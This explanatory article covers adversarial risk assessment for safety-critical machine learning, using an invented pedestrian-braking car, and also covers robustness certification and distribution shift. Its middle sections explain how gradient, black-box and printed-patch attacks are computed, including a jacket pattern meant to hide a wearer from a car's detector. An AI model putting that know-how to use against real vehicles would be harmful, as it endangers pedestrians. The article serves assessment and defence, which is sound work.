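# Adversarial risk assessment for safety-critical machine-learning systems

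## What must a risk assessment of a machine-learning component show?

Adversarial risk assessment is the study of how a machine-learning system could harm people when its inputs are difficult or have been tampered with. Safety engineers ask how a system can cause harm, how likely that harm is and what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable. Machine-learning researchers attack a trained model, or change the conditions under which its inputs arise, and count how often it errs. Developers now put learned components into cars, avionics, traffic control and medical imaging, so somebody has to use the researchers' error counts to answer the engineers' questions.

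*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes practice up to the end of 2024. The committee's main finding is that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities differ in methods, standards and culture, and it saw minimal interaction between them. Machine-learning researchers have mostly measured components in isolation, but safety is a property of the whole system.

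### Hazards, risks and a car that brakes for pedestrians

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car that fails to brake for something ahead is in a hazardous state, but harm does not always follow. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that harder braking a moment later may make up for the lapse, or the driver in front may accelerate or change lane.

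Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can be compared on one scale. No system has zero risk. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. For example, the same aircraft has a different limit in commercial service than in military service.

An ML component, such as a pedestrian detector, is a part of a system and learns its behaviour from data. A failure mode is a specific way a part can fail to do what its users require. A pedestrian detector can miss a person, put the person in the wrong place, report a person who is not there, or respond too late. Hazards belong to the whole system, so a missed pedestrian becomes a hazard only if nothing else makes the car brake.

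The example throughout is an invented car. Its camera feeds images to a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters adjusted by training. Its radar feeds conventional software written by programmers. The car brakes if either the camera channel or the radar channel detects a pedestrian. An encounter is one approach to one pedestrian for whom the car should brake. The camera channel misses the pedestrian in 1 in 100 encounters, the radar channel misses in 1 in 100, and the brakes fail in 1 in a million. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

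### The steps of a functional safety assessment

A functional safety assessment is the established procedure for determining whether such a car is safe enough. The National Academies committee divides it into eight basic steps, applied here to the hypothetical car.

1. Hazard analysis. Engineers look for the hazards, their causes and their consequences. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian. It might also brake hard for nothing, and a following car might run into it.
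2. Risk assessment. They estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, and so decide which ones need safeguards most.
3. Mitigation development. They devise a measure against each risk. The radar channel is one.
4. Safety requirements specification. They write down what the system and each measure must achieve, and how to test it. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague, as Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains: the requirement has to fix what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.
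5. Design and development. They build the system to those requirements.
6. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the system serves its safety purpose.
7. Maintenance and monitoring. They watch the cars in use for anomalies and decline, and update them.
8. Certification and documentation. They record the evidence and, where the law or the industry demands it, obtain a certificate.

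Adversarial tests are part of verification in this scheme, but the committee wants engineers to include attacks much earlier, in the catalogue of scenarios from which they derive the requirements. The order matters because a tester who does not know which errors lead to a hazard will count a missed pedestrian at 10 metres and one at 200 metres as equally bad.

All of these requirements hold within an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather and light. For the invented car, it might be city streets by day and night, without snow. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 critique of safety definitions, points out that somebody must also keep the vehicle inside the domain, and that in an autonomous vehicle this job falls by default to the vehicle's own systems. The National Academies committee warns that if the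 part that recognises snow is an ML component, it will also make mistakes, and the car will sometimes keep driving in conditions it was not designed for.

### Three sources of harm

Safety engineers traditionally distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure results from degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, such as when an aging part causes a radar unit to stop working. Engineers can estimate the rate of such failures from experience with many units and guard against them with spare units and timely replacement.

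A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018) quotes the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, under which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can remove such a failure. If a programmer confuses metres with feet in the radar software, every car of the series has the fault, and the failure occurs whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, "with a probability equal to 1" in the words of a technical report on reliability. A second radar with the same software would have the same fault, so adding one would not help.

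According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), carmakers then saw that the limitations of a piece of equipment could also violate a safety goal, even when no system in the vehicle had failed. This is called functional insufficiency. ISO (2022), the international standards body, recognises two forms of it, inadequate specification and inadequate performance of the electronics and software. For example, a detector may be specified for too short a range, or it may have the right range but find too few obstacles.

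In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down under any lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial but one. Road workers wear similar strips to be easier to see. No component had broken, and no one was attacking the cars. Kidd and Spivey could not tell why the two systems did not respond, and concluded that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. The Forester's result shows that at least one production car can do the task.

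Most errors of an ML component are of this kind. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a total of errors on the training data. It rarely brings that total to zero, and even a total of zero would guarantee nothing about new images. A network that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 may therefore be working exactly as its developers built it. Burton describes the path from there to harm as a chain. The training data contain few people in rain capes, say, and so the network is weak on capes. A person in a cape steps into the road, which is the triggering condition. The network misses the person, no later check makes up for the miss, and the car does not brake. (The computer that runs the network can of course also break or contain a programming mistake, and the older categories cover that.)

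Some specialists would classify the network's errors as systematic. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) puts biased datasets and fragile models in this category, akin to classical software bugs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) similarly argues that existing methods of failure analysis apply because the failure is still a wrong output for a given input, though the fault may lie in the training set or the learning algorithm. This view has some merit, since a typical detector network is deterministic. If it misses a person in an image, it will miss that person every time it processes the same image, and every car of the series shares the weakness. When engineers nonetheless assign the network a probability of failure, as in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the probability reflects uncertainty about which images the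 car will encounter on the road.

Fixing a learned component differs from fixing a bug in conventional software. Engineers can check a conventional radar program against a written specification and correct the line that departs from it. The National Academies committee observes that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The component's behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters, which engineers cannot inspect for gaps and errors. Ordinary software checks will find a division by zero in the program that runs the network, but Burton considers them poorly suited to finding errors caused by insufficient training data. A developer who learns that a network misses people wearing reflective strips can add images of such people and retrain it. Retraining changes many parameters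 at once and may affect how the network detects people in ordinary coats, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests.

### Ordinary error, distribution shift and adversarial input

The same wrong output, such as "no pedestrian", can have different causes, and an assessor who confuses them will misjudge both how often the error occurs and how to fix it.

If a network misses a person half hidden behind a parked van at dusk, in a street like thousands of others in the training data, it has made an ordinary error on familiar input. The image may be ambiguous, an annotator may have drawn boxes badly, or the network may have learned a misleading cue, like the system in the National Academies report that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Developers can measure how often such errors occur on test images kept out of training, and the rate stays fairly stable as long as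 the mix of inputs does. More data, better labels and better sensors reduce these errors, but some will remain because objects such as the van block part of the camera's view.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when the manufacturer sells the car in a northern city, where pedestrians wear bulky winter coats and appear against a background of snow. The committee lists three causes. The training data may have covered part of the operational design domain poorly, they may have come from a simulator, or situations that used to be rare may have become common. In the northern city, the error rate rises for every car at once and stays high for as long as the conditions last, and the earlier test results do not reveal the increase. Developers can collect data from the new conditions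 and retrain the model, or exclude those conditions from the domain. They can also add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but such detectors are unreliable too. A network learns only the features its training task required, so a detector may classify an object as familiar when it is new in some other respect.

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or arranged to make the model err. In a well-known demonstration, a change too faint for the human eye made an image network classify a school bus as an ostrich. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each add up to a large change overall, and an attacker can choose those changes to push the image across the network's learned boundary between two classes. Researchers have also fooled vision systems with physical stickers. Against the invented car, an attacker might print a pattern on a jacket that hides its wearer from the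 network. How often this happens depends on whether anyone wants to do it and can, which developers cannot learn from any set of images. A pattern that works once may work repeatedly, and other people can copy it. Training on more everyday street scenes is a weak remedy, but developers can train on attacked images, and engineers can rely on a sensor that the pattern does not affect, such as the radar.

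Cases from the road can be hard to classify. The reflective strips had much the same effect as a hostile pattern would have, though no attacker was involved. The cause was distribution shift if the manufacturers' training data contained hardly any such clothing and ordinary error if the data contained plenty, but nobody outside the companies can say which. The applicable standard also depends on intent, because the ISO standard on functional insufficiencies excludes cybersecurity threats. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, leaves out attacks for that reason.

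### From errors on a dataset to harm on the road

Suppose that the developers of the invented car test its network on 10,000 images of pedestrians and it misses 100 of them. This result alone does not establish that the camera misses 1 in 100 encounters, because an encounter is a sequence of images. Czarnecki and Kuwajima stress that a single missed image is seldom dangerous, while a persistent miss can cause a collision. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 90 during a three-second approach. If the misses are scattered evenly, the network misses about one image in a typical approach, and the car brakes a thirtieth of a second late at worst. If the network instead misses one pedestrian in every 100 throughout the approach and always detects the other 99, the camera channel fails in 1 encounter out of 100. Both cases produce the same 1 percent miss rate in the test. The second case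 is plausible because the output of such a network depends only on the current image, and successive images of one person look much alike.

The mix of conditions matters as much. Burton requires a minimum probability that the component's output is good enough, given that the assumptions about the operating domain hold. That probability weights each possible input by how often it occurs in use (the operational profile), whereas a test counts each of its inputs once. Suppose the camera channel misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 5.5 percent at night. On a test set with 90 percent daytime encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.0 percent. For an owner who meets 40 percent of pedestrians at night, the same network misses 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.5 percent, even without an attacker. Burton concedes that nobody can know the true weighting perfectly for something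 as varied as driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

Tests that seek out hard cases are even less able to show how often a system will fail in use. The three cars that Kidd and Spivey tested hit the dummy in 59 percent of 167 trials. The researchers had chosen difficult conditions, and they ended a series early once a car had plainly failed to respond or had twice nearly stopped, so the 59 percent does not estimate a pedestrian's chance of being hit. A test can also make a system look safer than it is. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the regular night-time test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American body where Kidd and Spivey work. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to the institute's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

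The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee correctly labels 97.0 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The committee compares this with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a wrong label on a photograph hurts nobody and the requirement applies to a complete system. Allowing for this, the committee concludes that learning alone will not close the gap, and that engineers have to design systems that meet the requirement even though the learned component cannot, for instance by adding radar or lidar.

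The decision to sell the hypothetical car therefore depends on how often it will hit someone and how badly that person will be hurt, given its radar, its brakes and the streets where its owners drive. IIHS has measured part of this for automatic brakes that detect pedestrians. As a class, they reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads. Those figures come from crashes that have already happened, whereas before the first sale the assessor must estimate the risk of harm in use from a count of errors on a dataset.

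## How are adversarial inputs found, and what does a robustness score mean?

Like an ordinary accuracy test, an adversarial test counts a model's errors on a dataset, but the tester first alters each image to try to make the model err. The count depends on how large an alteration the tester allows, how much she knows about the model and how hard she searches for alterations that cause errors. Readers can't interpret a published score such as "71 percent robust accuracy" without knowing those conditions.

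### The threat model

Security specialists write the conditions down as a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, distinguishes targeted attacks, which steer a model towards a particular wrong output, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong output. An attacker may also want only to lower the model's confidence. The goal matters for the invented car because a network may resist attacks that hide a pedestrian but not attacks that make the car brake for nothing, or the reverse.

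Attackers are usually divided into white-box attackers, who have the network's structure and parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only observe its outputs. Meyers warns that a black-box attacker can learn much of what a white-box attacker knows through queries. A simple model with p inputs, such as a logistic regression, has p + 1 unknown parameters, so an attacker who receives its confidence values needs only p + 1 queries to solve for all of them. For a large model, the thesis cites a copy that kept 90 percent of the original's performance after 100,000 queries. Someone who buys one of the cars can query its network as often as they like, so a safety assessor has little reason to assume that an attacker lacks knowledge of the network.

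Access concerns the place and time at which the attacker can intervene. He may be able to change the digital image on its way from the camera to the network, or he may only be able to put objects in the street. (NIST, the US standards institute, has a taxonomy of attacks that also includes tampering with the training data.)

The last item is the permitted change, which researchers usually limit with a norm, a measure of the change's size. An image is a list of colour values, each from 0 to 255. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The so-called L0 norm counts how many values or pixels have changed, regardless of how much. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to just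 five.

The limit largely determines the score. If it is zero, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. If it is 255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, and robust accuracy falls to zero for any network that doesn't give every picture the same answer.

### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial robustness is whether a model stays correct under the worst change within a stated limit. The search for that change is an optimisation problem:

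max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y the right answer, δ the change, f the network and ε the limit. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces and the attacker tries to increase. The set of permitted changes, called a norm ball, is too large to search exhaustively. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values. With a limit of 8 steps up or down, each value can take 17 settings, so there are 17 to the power of 3,072 candidates.

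Attackers get around this by using the gradient. During training, a computer calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The same calculation works for each colour value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, uses this calculation repeatedly. Its L-infinity form works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
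2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the norm ball. Any value that has moved further than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 goes back into range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the network's answer is still right, try again from another random start.

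With α as the step size, one round is

x_next = Proj[x + α · sign(∇L(f(x), y))]

With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a colour value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its gradient stays positive. The fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that no permitted change can make it misclassify. An attack can find a change that causes an error but can't prove that none exists. If PGD fails on an image, the image may be safe, or the search may have stopped at a local peak of the loss and missed a higher one. A score measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

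### Attacks without the network's gradients

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, but he can estimate it. If the network returns confidence values, he alters a few pixels at a time and keeps the alterations that lower the confidence. If it returns only a label, he needs a method like HopSkipJump. He starts with an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image, the one he wants to attack, halving the distance until he finds the boundary where the answer flips. He then queries many random points near that boundary. The directions in which the answer is wrong show roughly how the boundary is tilted, which he uses to choose a step that brings him closer to the original image. In the Meyers thesis experiments, HopSkipJump did about as well as attacks with full access to the network.

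An attacker can also find adversarial images without querying the target. He trains a surrogate network for the same task, runs PGD on it and tries the resulting images on the target. Many of them also fool the target, because networks that learned the same task from similar data tend to use similar features. Keeping its network secret therefore gives a carmaker only limited protection.

### Patterns that survive printing

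An attacker in the street can print a pattern and wear it, but cannot add a faint change to every pixel of a camera image. Such a patch covers only part of the image, though the attacker can use any colours within it.

He needs a pattern that works in many different images. At 40 km/h a car covers 33 metres in three seconds, so a pedestrian who is 40 metres away at the start is 7 metres away at the end and looks about six times as tall. Meanwhile the jacket turns and creases, and the headlights change its colours. A pattern computed for one photograph usually fails as soon as the view changes.

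Attackers deal with this by optimising over the variation. They look for the pattern p that makes the average loss as large as possible:

max E[L(f(A(x, p, t)), y)] over all patterns p

A is an operation that pastes the pattern into photograph x under a random transformation t, which sets properties such as size, angle and brightness, and E is the average over photographs and transformations. In each round the attacker pastes the current pattern into a batch of photographs, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. The attacker usually adds penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur, then prints the pattern and films it.

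The finished patch is reliable only under the kinds of variation simulated when it was computed. A patch computed for daylight may not work under a yellow street lamp, so testers have to report the distances, angles and lighting their physical test covered.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images with a single large gradient step, and the network still classifies 900 correctly. She might report 90 percent robust accuracy. A colleague who attacks the same images with 50 small steps from several random starts might find that the same network classifies only 300 correctly. The first score was higher because the search was weaker.

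Some defences make this mistake easy by making the gradient useless to the attacker. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network processes it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. Adversarial images still exist, because a slightly larger change can alter the rounded value, as when 105 becomes 112. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, and the search works again. Researchers call an attack designed for a particular defence an adaptive attack.

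Adaptive attacks have a long record of success. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obstructed gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Developers of later defences began to try adaptive attacks on their own work. According to *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public robustness benchmark, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that new adaptive attacks could still break many of these defences.

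The RobustBench benchmark tests every defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench* reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack gave almost every defence a lower robustness score than its original publication did. The benchmark excludes networks whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation for each input, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. Developers can tune a defence to a fixed test, so the organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they mark entries in the table where AutoAttack's result may be unreliable.

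The best-known table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which means an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In late 2020, the top model on RobustBench classified 91.10 percent of unaltered images correctly and 65.87 percent under attack. In a copy of the table from about 2024, in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, the top model scored 93.27 and 71.07 percent. Its developers had added 50 million synthetic images to its training data. The record for 2026 may well be higher. Out of 100 images, the later model gets about 7 wrong without any attack and about 22 more under attack. This is steady progress, but the task is very easy compared with that of a car, which must find people of any size in a cluttered street.

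### What a proof adds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the network's answer. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If attacks succeed on 300 of 1,000 images and proofs succeed on 500, the true robust accuracy is between 50 and 70 percent, and the remaining 200 images are undecided.

Exact verification tools obtain such proofs by computing with whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a toy network takes an input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs a = max(0, x), another outputs b = max(0, −x), and the score is 1.5 − a − b. The tool must prove that the score stays above zero. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick bound puts the score at −0.5 or more, which is inconclusive. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and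 the score is again at least 0.5, so the property holds for every input in the range.

Every unit of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases to check. Good tools tighten the bounds so that they rarely have to split into cases, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in general.

The historical case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to replace a very large table of manoeuvres. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool that could check requirements such as "if an intruder is near and approaches from the left, advise a strong right turn" for every combination of inputs in a stated range. It proved some properties, found counterexamples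 to others and ran out of time on the rest.

ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write the dangerous situation as a set of inequalities. Nobody can do the same for a pedestrian detector, because no list of inequalities on pixel values picks out exactly the images that contain a person. Image researchers usually take one photograph with a known label and prove only that the model's answer is constant in a small norm ball around it, so a photograph of the same person taken from a metre to the left needs a separate proof.

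The same 45 networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, still appear in the field's annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools from 11 teams and 30 sets of problems, with 3,618 problems in all. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds computed on graphics processors with splitting.

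The largest network on which these tools now compete has about 150,000 input values and 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its problem set has only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10, the average limit is about 100 seconds per problem. A developer checking 10,000 test images at that limit could need up to 12 days on one machine, and would have to repeat the work after every retraining.

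The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include one problem set only to catch tools that claim false proofs. SobolBox, one of the entrants, sometimes reports that a property holds on the basis of sampling, and these results are unsound according to its own description. Two researchers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many tools use exact real numbers in their proofs, while the deployed network rounds to a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to a boundary can change status depending on the software that runs the network. An assessor who accepts a certificate should therefore ask which tool produced it and whether the proof covers the arithmetic of the car's own computer.

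### Randomised smoothing

For networks that are too large for exact tools, researchers can certify a modified version. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most frequent answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up, then no change with an L2 norm below

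R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. When only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case among all networks that return class A on 90 percent of the noisy copies. This is a network whose decision boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the attacker's change. Shifting the image a distance d towards that plane lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ), which reaches one half at d = 0.64 when σ = 0.5. Every other such network can withstand a shift at least this large. The proof does not depend on the network's internal structure, so the method works for networks of any size.

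Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 at 99.9 percent confidence, and with noise of 0.5 the radius is about 1.23. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run it on the road as well. With 100 copies of each image and 30 images a second, the network would have to run 3,000 times a second.

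With each colour value scaled from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 norm of 0.64 could shift a single value by 64 percent of its range. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same change shifts each value by about 3 steps in 255, and over an image with 150,000 values, by less than half a step. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so a certificate of 0.64 does not cover all the changes that the RobustBench table allows.

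### What the score leaves out

Most changes that matter to a driver are large in all of these norms. If a cloud halves the brightness of a scene, a colour value of 200 drops to 100, far beyond a limit of 8. If the camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the values along the edge between dark trousers and a pale pavement may jump by 150 or more. Neither change troubles a human observer, but a certificate for a small norm ball doesn't cover them. Conversely, an attacker who can add a faint pattern to every pixel probably has access to the car's electronics and could blank the image instead.

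Engineers can instead state the requirement in terms of the disturbance. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. The engineer specifies a type and strength of disturbance, such as blur from a vibrating camera or lost pixel columns from a failing sensor, and the largest deviation in the model's behaviour that the system can tolerate. A tool applies the disturbance to the test images and compares the model's performance with and without it. If the model narrowly fails, the engineer may weaken the disturbance until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find the model's limit, but the model still hasn't met the original requirement. The programme tried the procedure on tasks such as inspecting welds and has kept the results confidential.

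Verification can also use quantities such as distance instead of pixel values. One problem set in the 2026 contest includes networks that generate camera images of a vehicle ahead from a few numbers, including its distance, so the tool can check a range of distances. The proof covers only the generated images, and someone still has to show that real images resemble them closely enough.

Meyers argues more broadly that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how a model performs against real attackers. The main evidence is the first paper of the thesis, a study with two co-authors. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and a simpler one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried hundreds of combinations of attacks, defences and settings. They ran each of eight attacks, including PGD, HopSkipJump and an adversarial patch, on 100 images with a small computing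 budget. On CIFAR-10, no defence helped against all eight attacks, and every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, could corrupt 80 percent of the images within the study's limit. With 100 images, the margin of error on that figure is about 8 percentage points.

These results support the claim that a good score against one attack does not predict the score against another. They do not extend to real attackers, because the study used only benchmark images and included no attacker with a practical aim. Most of the defences were also simple, such as rounding or adding noise, and the networks were reference models that others had published years earlier.

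The study also tries to connect its measurements to safety standards, but the comparison is flawed because its failure rates depend on the speed of the attacker's computer. It divides the number of errors by the seconds of computing time the attack took, which gives roughly 0.1 failures a second on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. It then compares these figures with a tolerable rate of one in a billion per second. A faster processor would raise the same network's "failure rate", as the study points out, but would not change the number of pedestrians hit per hour of driving. The timing does indicate how much an attack costs to run. In a later paper of the thesis, attacks costing pennies defeated models that had cost several dollars to train.

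Robust accuracy is not a failure rate. A score of 71 percent does not imply that the car will miss 29 pedestrians in 100, because the score is measured against pixel changes chosen to do the most damage, and the changes caused by rain and dirt are not chosen that way. The miss rate could also exceed 29 percent, since darkness or unusual clothing can change an image by far more than the permitted limit. A probability of failure depends on the operational profile, which describes how often the car meets each condition, and a norm ball defines the permitted changes without their frequencies. (Probabilistic robustness is a different quantity that replaces the worst change with random changes from a stated distribution.) For the invented car, a successful attack on the camera network shows the assessor a failure mode and the conditions that produce it, but the 1-in-100 miss rate per encounter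 has to come from other measurements.

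## How is distribution shift measured and detected?

Most changes in a car's driving conditions, such as dusk, rain, or the owner's move to another city, are not caused by an attacker. Before the car is sold, developers can measure how much such changes raise the error rate. They can also add a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response, such as slowing the car, if any look wrong.

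### Kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which presents a dataset for studying shift, gives the three usual definitions.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y | x) between input and label stays the same. If a car's owner starts commuting at night in the rain, the car's camera records darker, blurrier images, but the correct label for a person in them is still "person".

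In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the appearance of each class, p(x | y), does not. Near a stadium on match day, 30 percent of images might contain pedestrians instead of 3 percent. The network misses pedestrians in the same fraction of these images as before, so it misses them in ten times as many images.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same image now needs a different answer. Suppose the manufacturer enters a country where drivers must stop for anyone waiting at a crossing. The correct response to an image of a woman waiting on the kerb changes from "carry on" to "brake". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift, because nothing in the training data reflects the change. A monitor that checks only the images cannot detect it, because they look the same as before.

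Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs also use the term semantic shift, which means the appearance of classes that were absent from training, such as the first delivery robots on the pavement. Some surveys, including *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), group it with concept shift.

### One network, two error rates

The earlier calculation for day and night was a case of covariate shift, and the same weighting applies to any pair of conditions. Suppose now that the invented car meets pedestrians only in clear daylight, where the camera misses 0.5 percent, and in night rain, where it misses 10 percent. If w is the share of encounters in night rain, then

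miss rate = (1 − w) × 0.5% + w × 10%

The rate rises from about 1 percent (0.475 + 0.5) when w is 5 percent to 3.35 percent (0.35 + 3.0) when w is 30 percent.

The manufacturer can estimate w from weather records and driving times without labelling any images. The 10 percent is harder to estimate, because rare conditions also have the fewest test cases. A test of 1,000 encounters with the first mix contains only 50 in night rain, and so about 5 misses. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is then about 3 to 22 percent. For the owner with 30 percent night rain, the overall rate could be from 1.3 to 6.9 percent. The formula can't be applied to a condition, such as snow, in which nobody has measured a rate.

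### Corruption suites and split datasets

The easiest way to measure such rates is to corrupt existing test images by computer. ImageNet-C, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity. The image labels are already known and only the corruption differs, so accuracy with and without it can be compared directly. The results can still depend on details a driver would not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classified 57 percent of images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise, but only 10 percent when the same test used the published files, which JPEG compression had slightly altered.

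The alternative is to collect real images and split them by condition, place or time. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. They then tested the detectors on fog, rain, snow and night images from a second collection, ACDC. They measured average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false reports. It fell by up to 62.9 percent at night, which would take a daytime score of 60 down to about 22. The least robust detector, DETR, kept 69 percent of its clear-weather score on average over the four conditions.

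Differences in camera, streets and labelling may account for part of the fall, since Mahin and colleagues took their clear and bad-weather images from different collections. They go too far in attributing it solely to the conditions. The night set also contains 829 people but only 22 trucks, so in an average that weights every class equally, one truck counts for about as much as 38 people.

Other splits test shifts in time of day or place. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance when a detector trained on daytime data from BDD100K is tested on nighttime data from the same dataset. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) trains on scenes from Boston and tests on scenes from Singapore.

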